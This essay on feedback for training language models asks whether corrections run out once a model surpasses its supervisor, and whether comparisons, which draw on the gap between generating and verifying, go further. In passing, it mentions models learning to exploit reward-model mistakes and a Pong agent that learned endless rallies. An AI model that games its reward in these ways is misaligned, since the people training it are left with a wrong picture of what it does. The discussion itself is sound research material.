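# Why correction feedback is limited by the supervisor's own ability to produce answers

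## Kinds of feedback and what each asks of the supervisor

Companies first train large language models to predict text, then train them further on feedback about their answers. The supervisor is the person or model who gives that feedback. Some supervisors choose between answers, and others correct an answer by writing a better version of it. A correction carries far more information than a choice, but the supervisor has to be able to come up with the improvement. Once a model writes better than its supervisor, the supervisor may have nothing left to add, even if they can still see which of two answers is better.

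### Four responses to one answer

Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues illustrate the kinds of feedback with a translation error in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation. The Portuguese sentence "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa" means that the best food in the world is Portuguese, but the model has translated it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A reviewer can respond to this error in four ways.

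A reviewer can compare two translations and state which is better. They need to read both and recognise the better one, but they don't need to be able to write a passable translation. The learner (the model in training) receives only the ordering, without a reason. Some annotation projects also ask how strong the preference is, which gets a little more information from each judgement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, has six grades running from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other, plus an option for rejecting both answers.

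A model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. But comparisons can mislead when supervisors fail to recognize a good answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which answers of type A always look worth 1 to the evaluator, while answers of type B look worth 10 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. Type A wins most of the comparisons even though type B has the higher average value, 4.

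The reviewer can instead write a critique, such as "the meaning is reversed, and the verb doesn't agree with its subject." The reviewer has to find and describe the fault but doesn't have to fix it. For an eight-word sentence, the fix is obvious once someone points out the problem, but a reader of a long mathematical proof can be quite sure that one step doesn't follow and have no idea how to fix it. The learner finds out what is wrong and often where, but someone or something still has to produce the better answer.

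A correction requires more of the reviewer, who now changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". The reviewer has to find each fault, supply a replacement, and be able to tell that the replacement is an improvement. The learner gets a complete text that is better than its own, and the differences between the two versions mark the places that needed work. Casper and colleagues describe corrections as relatively high in effort and dependent on the evaluator's skill, one instance of a general trade-off between how rich feedback is and how easily people can give it.

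Finally, the reviewer can ignore the model's attempt and translate the Portuguese sentence from scratch. This is a demonstration, which requires the full skill of translation. It gives the model a complete, good translation but doesn't identify what was wrong with its own.

In practice, annotation projects mix these kinds of feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes annotators picking the better of two responses and grading how strongly they preferred it. They could then improve the chosen response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

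Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had one pool of annotators write critiques of two to ten sentences and a separate pool edit the answers to match. In the early rounds, many editors ignored the critiques and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers looked at the disagreements, the critics were right much more often. The researchers attribute this to incentives, because an editor who admits to a serious fault then has to fix it, while a critic doesn't. So a bad edit isn't always evidence that the editor lacked the ability to make a good one.

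### What training does with the feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. For each prompt, training raises the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the supervisor's text. Demonstrations are the natural training data for SFT.

Comparisons need another route, because a preference isn't a text to copy. The usual answer is a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Most developers fit it with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a supervisor prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

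P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the supervisors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the full training sequence in 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finished with reinforcement learning on another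 31,000 prompts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), an answer's score is how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the starting model (on a logarithmic scale, times a constant). Training on a pair of answers raises the better one's score relative to the worse one's.

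A correction can be used in both kinds of training. The developer can discard the original translation and use SFT on the reviewer's version, as if it were a demonstration. Or they can keep both, mark the corrected version as preferred, and use the pair for DPO or to train a reward model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adds a third use, in which the size of the edit is a penalty that the model learns to reduce.

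The choice between SFT and a preference pair matters most when an edit is incomplete. Suppose the reviewer changes "are" to "is" but overlooks "worst". SFT then trains the model to produce a grammatical sentence that means the opposite of the Portuguese. The preference pair records only that the new version is better than the old one, which is true. Misra and colleagues make the general argument that users may only partly improve an answer, and that imitating the result can teach the model to fall short too. But an edit that makes the answer worse is bad for both methods, because SFT trains the model to copy the error and the preference pair labels the worse answer as the better one.

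### Bandit feedback and full information

Learning theorists have standard terms for how much a learner finds out from each attempt. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* explains them with a gambler who pulls one of a slot machine's K arms each round and pays its cost. With full information, the gambler then sees what every arm would have cost in that round, while with bandit feedback they see only the cost of the arm they pulled. Regret measures how badly the gambler has done, as their total cost minus what they would have paid by pulling the best single arm every time.

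For a language model, each "arm" is a possible answer. Bandit feedback is the value of only the answer the model gave, while full information would include the value of every answer it could have given. Lambert points out that RLHF has the bandit form because the reward applies to the whole response.

With three arms this hardly matters, since the gambler can try them all, but it matters a great deal when the arms are all the texts of a given length. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard rates. Over T rounds with K arms, no learner with bandit feedback can guarantee a regret much below √(KT), whereas a learner with full information can get down to about √(T log K). If answers are 100 tokens long, with 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the aim is an average shortfall of 0.1 per answer.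 Ignoring constant factors, the learner needs around 110,000 rounds with full information and around 10⁴⁷² with bandit feedback.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* for problems that a learner must solve in L steps, with S options at each step. Their bound on the difficulty of learning grows as S to the power L if the only feedback is whether the entire solution is right. With ten options and six steps, S to the power L is a million. If the feedback is the full correct solution, the bound stays constant however long the problem is.

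These worst cases apply to options that are unrelated to one another, which texts are not. Two answers that differ by a comma are usually about equally good, and a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on sensible sentences, which is a large part of why RLHF works at all. A reward model also helps supply the missing information. It is trained on comparisons of a tiny sample of texts but can score any text, including those nobody has looked at, so its scores serve as a guess at full information. The guess gets worse the further an answer lies from that sample.

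A correction falls between bandit feedback and full information. The supervisor doesn't reveal the value of every text, but they do hand over one particular better text, which the learner might never have stumbled on by itself. (Coactive learning is the branch of theory that studies feedback of this kind.)

### Producing an answer and recognising one

All of this matters more because recognising a good answer usually seems easier than writing one. This difference in difficulty is called the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the example of someone who can't recall a name but may still pick it out of a list at once. They also mention people who recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but could never reproduce it, though there is no objective measure to check their judgement against.

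Mathematics has cleaner examples. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points takes only a moment, because it just requires confirming that each point appears once and every step follows an existing link. Finding a route by trying possible orders could take some 60 quadrillion attempts. There are cleverer methods, but none is known to be fast on every network. Whether such a method could exist is a form of the P versus NP question, which is still open.

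A single model can judge answers that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model of about a billion parameters scored proposed Hamiltonian cycles using its own probabilities, as in DPO. The model accurately distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones but could not generate a single correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

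Davidson and colleagues found something similar for plain facts. They invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained models from four families on them. In every family, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, though the gap mostly closed with enough training. But recognition isn't always more reliable than production. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

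### Three limits on a supervisor

For a given task, a supervisor has three limits, each a level of answer quality. The writing limit is the quality of the best answer they can produce from scratch. The editing limit is the quality above which they can no longer improve an answer they are given. The judging limit is the quality above which they can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

The claim under discussion is that reviewers can improve answers only up to the quality they can write themselves, but can judge answers better than that. Suppose a reviewer writes translations that score 60 out of 100 and can reliably rank translations that score up to 80. When the model's translations score 40, any kind of feedback will help. At 70, on this view, the reviewer can no longer improve the translations but can still compare them reliably. At 90, the reviewer can't usefully do either.

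The scheme makes two separate assumptions. The first is that the judging limit is higher than the writing limit, which means the generation–verification gap is real for the task and supervisor in question. The second, which is less obvious, is that the editing limit equals the writing limit. An editor starts from the model's text, and a reviewer who could never have written a translation worth 70 may still notice a misspelled name in one. Critiques don't fit the scheme neatly, because a critic has to find the fault but doesn't have to fix it.

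Current practice offers some support for the idea that people can judge answers that are better than the ones they can write. Lambert reports that stronger models now write better SFT answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading labs still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Those comparisons may be valuable because people can still judge answers they couldn't write, but labs may also simply want to know what their customers like, which a model can't determine by writing well.

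Evidence on the editing limit is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues removed two groups of answers before any editing began. They dropped those that most annotators called "not helpful" because these needed a complete rewrite, which is effectively a demonstration. They also dropped those that most annotators called "perfectly helpful", reasoning that nobody could meaningfully improve them. Some of these answers may have had faults that the annotators couldn't see, and the rating doesn't distinguish them from answers with no faults.

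## The case that corrections stop where the supervisor's own ability stops

The idea that supervisors can still compare outputs when they can no longer correct them developed in work on simulated robots and video games, where it's easy to find things a person can recognise but can't do.

### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A correction helps the model only if the corrected answer is better than the original.
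2. The supervisor has to produce that better answer.
3. A strong enough model gives answers that the supervisor can't improve.
4. To compare two answers, the supervisor only has to recognise the better one, and they can still do this when both are better than anything they could have produced.
5. So comparisons go on teaching a strong model after corrections have stopped.

The conclusion holds as long as the supervisor's editing limit is below their judging limit, even if they can edit answers to a higher standard than they can write. Suppose the reviewer who can write translations that score 60 and rank translations that score up to 80 can also improve a model's translations up to 72. Corrections then remain useful above 60, but between 72 and 80 the model still learns only from comparisons.

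Reviewers who deliberately improve an answer know that the new version is better, so they can also compare the two versions. But those versions differ only where the reviewer changed something, while two answers that a model writes independently may differ in every sentence. A reviewer who notices a misspelled name in a translated novel may not know which of two complete translations is better. In principle, someone could still make small corrections after losing the ability to choose between the model's answers. Supporters of the argument assume that people can judge work at that level, but whether they can is an empirical question.

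### Three meanings of "capped"

Supporters often say that the supervisor's ability caps the model's, which can mean three different things.

People who make this case usually mean that a model trained to imitate its teacher ends up about as good as the teacher. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan from DeepMind, that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, though it may be faster and more consistent. Some models do surpass their teachers, for reasons that need separate treatment. The argument about imitation concerns demonstrations and doesn't carry over directly to corrections. If a reviewer whose own translations score 60 fixes a misspelled name in one that scores 70, the model gets a text to imitate that is well above the reviewer's own standard.

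Corrections can also dry up. A reviewer who sees nothing to improve returns the answer unchanged, which leaves no pair for DPO because the two versions are identical. SFT on unchanged answers achieves nothing either, on average. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and ∇ stands for the effect of a small adjustment to the model, the average push from imitating its own answers is

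Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model stays where it is. This assumes that the reviewer approves everything. If they approve some answers and discard others, the model can learn from the selection, but then the reviewer is judging answers and no longer correcting them.

Corrections do the most harm when they replace a good answer with a poorer one. Leike and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. A Go teacher correcting AlphaGo's play would presumably have replaced the move with a more conventional one, and training on many such corrections would make the program play more like a human. The same teacher would probably have preferred the conventional move in a comparison too. They could still have judged the result, since anyone who knows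 the rules can see who won. This is why Leike and colleagues want people to evaluate outcomes and leave the choice of individual moves to the system.

A supervisor who knows their own limits can avoid this kind of damage by leaving strong answers alone. The model then stops improving because it gets no more corrections, but it doesn't get worse.

### Teaching a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. One example was a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate the backflip, a person would have to choose the forces on the robot's joints at every moment of the jump. Correcting a failed attempt would hardly be easier, since the person would have to rewrite those forces so that the robot turned further and landed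 on its foot.

Instead, the person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. Training then followed the RLHF pattern, with a reward model that added up the rewards over each clip. The first clips showed an untrained robot moving more or less at random, and later clips came from its new attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

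Nobody had a score for backflips, so the evidence is the video. The researchers made the comparisons themselves. They also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks that do have scores, where 700 comparisons by contractors were enough to nearly match training on the real score.

The backflip supports the view well because people can recognise one far more easily than they can perform one. But the main reason people can't demonstrate the Hopper's backflip is that they don't have its body, and seeing whether a robot has turned over takes no expertise. By contrast, a reviewer whose model translates better than they do may be unable to improve a translation because they don't know the language well enough, which would also make the translation harder to judge.

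### Imitation and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested imitation against comparisons on nine video games. Some agents (the programs learning to play) only imitated demonstrations by an expert game tester, some learned only from comparisons, and others started with imitation and then learned from comparisons. None of the agents could see the game's score. In the most thorough training, an agent received 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play.

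Agents trained with demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table gives average scores in six games for agents trained with all 6,800 comparisons.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
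| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as games where the agents surpassed human performance. In Breakout the agents also scored above the demonstrator, but the results varied a great deal between runs. The tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while the trained agents won by 19, which they could not have done by faithfully copying the tester.

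In the racing game Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to the tester's relatively poor play. When they phased out imitation during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents needed the tester's help.

Some runs came closer to using corrections. The researchers automatically paired clips of the tester's play with clips of the agent's early play and labelled the tester's as better, much as a developer would label a corrected answer as better than the original. These pairs helped in three games where progress depends on exploring, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt in Breakout because the tester never used the winning strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks, so the tester's play was the wrong thing to prefer once the agent could find something better.

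How much this supports the view depends on who made the comparisons. In most runs, a program chose the clip that had earned more points, so its judgement was perfect. Those runs show that comparisons can take an agent past its demonstrator if the judge is right, but they don't show that people judge correctly. Human contractors made the comparisons in other runs. Enduro agents beat the tester in every condition, even though the contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning. But in Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and their agents did worse than those that learned from the program's choices.

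### From games to language models

Leike and colleagues made the idea an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They allow that "easier" could refer to labour, effort or the number of insights required. The argument about corrections depends on insights, because a developer can pay for more hours of labour, but more hours won't necessarily give a supervisor an insight they lack.

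The assumption is defended by analogy with the Hamiltonian cycles from the previous section, with the system as whoever proposes a route and the person as whoever checks it. The analogy works well for tasks with a definite test of success, but it is weaker for an essay or a business plan, where nobody can write down such a test.

Leike and colleagues also give an exception, which is that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as producing it. A supervisor told that 8,051 isn't prime has to work out whether that's true, which is the original problem. If the model adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the supervisor only has to multiply. So the advantage of comparisons can depend on how much of its reasoning the model shows.

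They also don't expect unaided people to be able to judge everything. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels, which someone would have to read in full to evaluate. They propose assistants that summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the grammar, which people would train by the same method. But a supervisor could use the same assistants to find and fix faults, so they might raise the limit on what people can edit as well as on what they can judge.

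Meta's researchers applied the argument to writing in 2023, after training the Llama 2 chat models. Many of them had at first preferred demonstrations because each one carries more information than a comparison. They came to think that supervised fine-tuning limits a model to the writing ability of the best annotators and also teaches it the mistakes of the worst. They thought annotators could still usefully compare answers they couldn't have written, just as people who aren't artists can appreciate and criticise art. As evidence, they reported that comparisons had steadily removed the model's worst answers. Removing those answers raises the average, but it doesn't show that annotators could correctly judge answers better than any they could write. People who can criticise art can presumably also write critiques, so the analogy supports written critiques as well as comparisons.

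*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also argues, more briefly, that reinforcement learning can train a model to be helpful without anyone having to demonstrate helpful behaviour.

These researchers were mainly explaining why comparisons can go further than demonstrations. Extending their argument to corrections requires the additional claim that editors soon run out of improvements too. Casper and colleagues do discuss corrections directly, but they combine two separate problems when they say that corrections take effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) provides some evidence on the effort involved, from a robotics experiment in which 12 people answered questions about which behaviour they preferred and another 12 corrected a robot by physically guiding it. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average for the preference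 questions and 31.7 for the corrections. Better equipment or higher pay could solve much of the effort problem, but a lack of skill is harder to fix and gets worse as models improve.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek argues that when models learn to copy human reasoning, their performance is "inherently capped" by the human examples. To avoid this, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model could write out its reasoning in any way, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's.

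For mathematics and code, though, DeepSeek's remedy was to have a program check the answers rather than have people compare them. The researchers avoided reward models there because a system can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They used comparisons for general helpfulness, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training risked the same kind of exploitation. They also returned to SFT for the finished R1 model, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek agrees that imitation holds a model back, but its experience gives only limited support for replacing imitation with comparisons.

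Lambert comes much closer to the original argument in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, saying that it is "far easier to judge than to generate" and that both people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons, but does not measure how much better than their own writing an answer can be while people can still judge it.

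### A better answer has to turn up first

The five steps leave out the condition that the model has to come up with the improvement itself, since a supervisor who compares answers doesn't add anything to them. If one answer in 1,000 contains a better idea, a pair has about a 0.2% chance of including such an answer. A supervisor who compares one pair for each of 1,000 prompts can expect to see about two of them, however good their judgement is.

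Montezuma's Revenge shows what happens when the condition fails. The player has to complete a long series of moves before earning any points, and an agent that starts from random play hardly ever does. Most pairs of clips showed two attempts that had earned nothing, and the judge marked them as equal. Agents trained on comparisons alone therefore made no progress, even though the judge was a program that never made a mistake. Agents that also had the tester's demonstrations reached about 3,000 points, because the demonstrations contained moves the agents wouldn't have found on their own.

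The same condition is visible in the formula that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training encourages or discourages each one according to how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the reward for format. If two of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a value of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, so there is no answer to encourage. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one correct answer in about 93% of groups. If its chance is 0.1%, it will do so in only 1.6% of groups. DeepSeek's reward came from an automatic check, but a person choosing among the same 16 wrong answers couldn't pick out a correct one either.

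A reward model relaxes the condition only a little, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer until the language model has written it, however highly the reward model would score it. Corrections and demonstrations don't have this problem, because the supervisor can supply text that the language model would almost never have produced.

Comparisons therefore depend on the model's ability much as corrections depend on the supervisor's. This fits the argument fairly well, since it concerns strong models, which are more likely to produce a good answer. Supervisors also need to keep comparing new answers as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Lambert likewise advises developers to collect comparisons on answers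 from the model being trained or a closely related one. Demonstrations don't have this restriction.

But Casper and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also makes a language model's answers less varied, and warn that errors in the reward model become hard to correct through feedback once the language model stops producing real alternatives. Lambert gives an example of two answers from test versions of ChatGPT that were so close in content that the developers would have learned very little from a choice between them.

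## The case for corrections: how much an edit tells the learner

Corrections supply improvements that the model might never find, and they build on what the model already does well. Most of a corrected answer usually comes from the model, so it can be better than anything the supervisor could have written.

### Twenty word choices

Suppose a translation requires 20 word choices. Each choice has 32 options, exactly one is right, and no choice affects the others. That allows 32²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ different translations, or about 10³⁰.

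A yes-or-no answer to "Is the new version better?" gives the learner at most 1 bit of information. An edit that puts the right word in place 7 gives it about 9 bits, because it identifies one of 20 places (log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits) and one of 32 possible words (5 bits).

Suppose the supervisor can supply the right word at 12 of the places. At 5 more they can't think of it but would recognise it, and at the remaining 3 they can do neither. The model's draft has the right word at 10 places, spread over all three groups.

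| What the supervisor can do | Places | Right in the draft | Right after six edits | Right after comparisons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the right word | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Only recognise it | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 16 | 18 |

The supervisor would get 12 words right writing alone, not counting lucky guesses. Six edits bring the model's draft to 16 right words, because the edited draft keeps the four that the supervisor couldn't have supplied.

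Comparisons can then fix the two places where the draft is still wrong but the supervisor would recognise the right word. Each place has 31 alternatives, so a model that tries them one at a time needs up to 62 comparisons to reach a score of 18. Without the edits, the model would have to repair eight places this way to reach the same score, which would take up to 248 comparisons.

These counts assume that the learner knows which places are wrong. If it doesn't, it may have to try every alternative at all 14 places that the supervisor left alone, which takes up to 434 comparisons. Without the edits, it would need up to 620. The six edits save 186 comparisons either way, but that's a much smaller share of the total in this case.

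Trying words one at a time is also slow, but it's necessary here because any two wrong words look equally bad to the supervisor. If the options were doses of a drug, and a dose closer to the right one always looked better, the supervisor could halve the range each time and find the right dose in about five comparisons. Eight places would then take about 40 comparisons.

### The limit on what the supervisor adds

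The supervisor's ability limits how many improvements they can make, but the edited answer can still be better than their own. Whether they can improve a draft depends on which mistakes it contains, so the limit of editing isn't a single level of quality. They can't improve a draft with only 12 right words if those are the same 12 they know, but they can improve one with 19 right words if they know the correct replacement for the one remaining wrong word.

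Often they won't, because models and people tend to find some of the same things easy. If the model masters the supervisor's 12 places before it learns any of the others, corrections run out at 12, while comparisons can go on to 17. The example shows that corrections run out when the model has learned what the supervisor knows, which may be well after the model has become the better translator. This is still consistent with the view that corrections run out before comparisons do.

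The supervisor also has to know the limits of their knowledge. An overconfident supervisor who replaced every word with their own choice would bring the 16 back down to 12. Real texts are also harder to correct than the example, since changing one word can make the next sentence wrong. A supervisor who spots a bad definition at the start of a proof may not be able to rewrite the ten steps that depend on it.

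### Information per label

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper on teaching robots, combines demonstrations with comparisons partly because a comparison gives at most 1 bit of information, much less than a demonstration does.

Even 1 bit is a best case, which requires two answers that seem equally likely to win and a judge who is always right. If the judge is right only 80% of the time, the most a comparison can convey is

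1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

But unreliable people also give unreliable demonstrations, and they can go wrong in many more ways when they can do anything than when they choose between two options. In a small example in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), comparisons reveal more about what a person wants when that person chooses erratically, and demonstrations reveal more when they choose well, with a sharp switch between the two. An editor choosing among 620 possible one-word changes is presumably in much the same position as a demonstrator, so an edit conveys the 9 bits only if the editor is usually right.

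*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that all possible comparisons together narrow down what a person wants strictly more than all possible corrections do. This is because a correction always compares two courses of action from the same starting point, whereas a person can compare any two courses of action. The proof does not cover how much a single label tells the learner. The advantage also mostly disappears for language models, because developers normally ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

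A more serious objection is that language models learn very well from feedback that contains very little information. The usual reinforcement learning methods extract roughly 1 bit from each attempt, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls this success puzzling because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single number at the end, while SFT learns something from every token.

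Pretraining probably explains part of this. Picking one translation out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, but if the pretrained model already produces the right translation once in 1,000 attempts, about 10 bits are enough. An edit that carries nine times as much information as a comparison still provides less information per hour if it takes ten times as long.

### Coactive learning

So far the example has involved only one translation, but in practice a model gets a new prompt each time and has to apply what it learned from earlier corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed a theory of this kind of learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) and developed it further in *Coactive Learning* (2015).

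In each round, the learner receives a context x, such as a search query or a text to translate, and presents an answer y. The supervisor returns a version ȳ that they like better, though it needn't be the best possible answer, y\*. The learner never sees U(x, y), the value the supervisor places on an answer, so it has to learn from the improved versions alone.

The theory needs some measure of how good the corrections are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the learner's answer and the best one, apart from an allowance ξ (the slack) for corrections that fall short:

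U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y\*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

If the draft is worth 40 and the best answer 100, an α of 0.1 requires the corrected version to be worth at least 46. In the translation example, the six edits supply 6 of the 10 missing words, which gives an α of 0.6. An edit that makes the answer worse needs a large slack, ξ. Any feedback, however bad, satisfies the condition for some combination of α and ξ, so the theory's guarantee is strong only if the slack is small. A weaker version of the condition requires improvement only on average, which allows supervisors to sometimes make answers worse.

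Their simplest learning method is the preference perceptron. It assumes that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of measurable features, so that U(x, y) = w\*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and w\* is the list of weights that matches the supervisor's taste. The learner starts with all its own weights w at zero and always presents the answer that scores highest under them. After each correction, it adds the features of the supervisor's version and subtracts those of its own:

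w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

If the supervisor deletes three exclamation marks from an email, the weight on exclamation marks drops by 3, and drafts with fewer of them score higher in future.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

where ‖w\*‖ is the length of the vector w\* and R is the greatest length that φ(x, y) can have. With no slack, the regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1 and α is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.1 after 1,600 rounds. If α is only 0.1, that takes 40,000. Small improvements slow the learner down but don't stop it from reaching the best answers, provided that the supervisor can go on improving answers that fall short of the best, which an outclassed supervisor can't.

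The proof compares the maximum length of w with how far the corrections push it. Each correction moves w by at most 2R. The learner presented y because it scored at least as high as ȳ under the current weights, so the correction never has a positive component along w. After T rounds, the length of w is therefore at most 2R√T, whereas T moves in the same direction could have made it 2RT.

Each correction also raises the dot product w\*·w by the value that the supervisor added, because w\*·[φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)] equals U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y). The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The supervisor's improvements therefore total at most 2R‖w\*‖√T, so the average improvement has to shrink as T grows. Since every improvement closes at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, the average gap has to shrink too.

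Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no method can do better than 1/√T in general, even if the supervisor returns the best possible answer every time. Their example is a series of questions so unrelated that nothing learned from one helps with the next. So the learner improves at the same rate, apart from the factor 1/α, whether the supervisor makes slight improvements or always supplies the best answer.

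### Who does the searching

The number of possible answers doesn't appear anywhere in the bound. The same isn't true of dueling-bandit feedback, in which the learner proposes both answers and the supervisor only says which is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the best achievable total regret over n rounds as roughly

(K / Δ) log n

where K is the number of options and Δ is the smallest margin by which the better of two options beats even odds. For the translation example, K would be about 10³⁰.

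The difference comes from who has to find the better answer. Of the 620 possible one-word changes to the draft, 10 are right, so a learner that picks one at random has a 1.6% chance of improving it, while an editor who knows the right word can write it in.

But the contrast between the two formulas exaggerates the advantage. The dueling-bandit formula treats the options as unrelated, while the perceptron can apply what it learns about exclamation marks to every email. A dueling-bandit learner that used features could generalise in the same way. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, say it's still easy to construct cases where such a learner needs an excessive amount of exploration, but that doesn't mean it always will. The perceptron also has to find its highest-scoring answer among all 10³⁰ in every round, which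 takes computing power but no extra feedback.

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) derive a bound of the same form for several kinds of feedback, including comparisons between the learner's choice and a random alternative. The bound depends on their assumption that the feedback, in every case, points to something that closes at least a fraction α of the gap. An editor who knows the subject may well meet this assumption, but it is much harder to meet with random alternatives from a large space of answers, because they usually won't be improvements.

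### People correcting search results and robot arms

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's ordinary behaviour contains the kind of improvements their theory requires. They used records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google, and built a "corrected" ranking by moving all clicked results to the top. Based on five assessors' relevance judgements, the new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, nothing had changed.

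Some of the students had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order, or with the top two swapped, and their clicks improved those rankings too. But the study only lowered the quality of the results, so it didn't test results so good that the students would have struggled to improve them.

Robot arms are a better test of whether people can improve something they couldn't have produced. To demonstrate a movement, a person has to guide every joint of the arm through the whole movement, and skill at the task itself may not help much. Schmittle and colleagues cite a study that found hardly any relation between how well people assembled parts by hand and how well they did it by guiding a robot.

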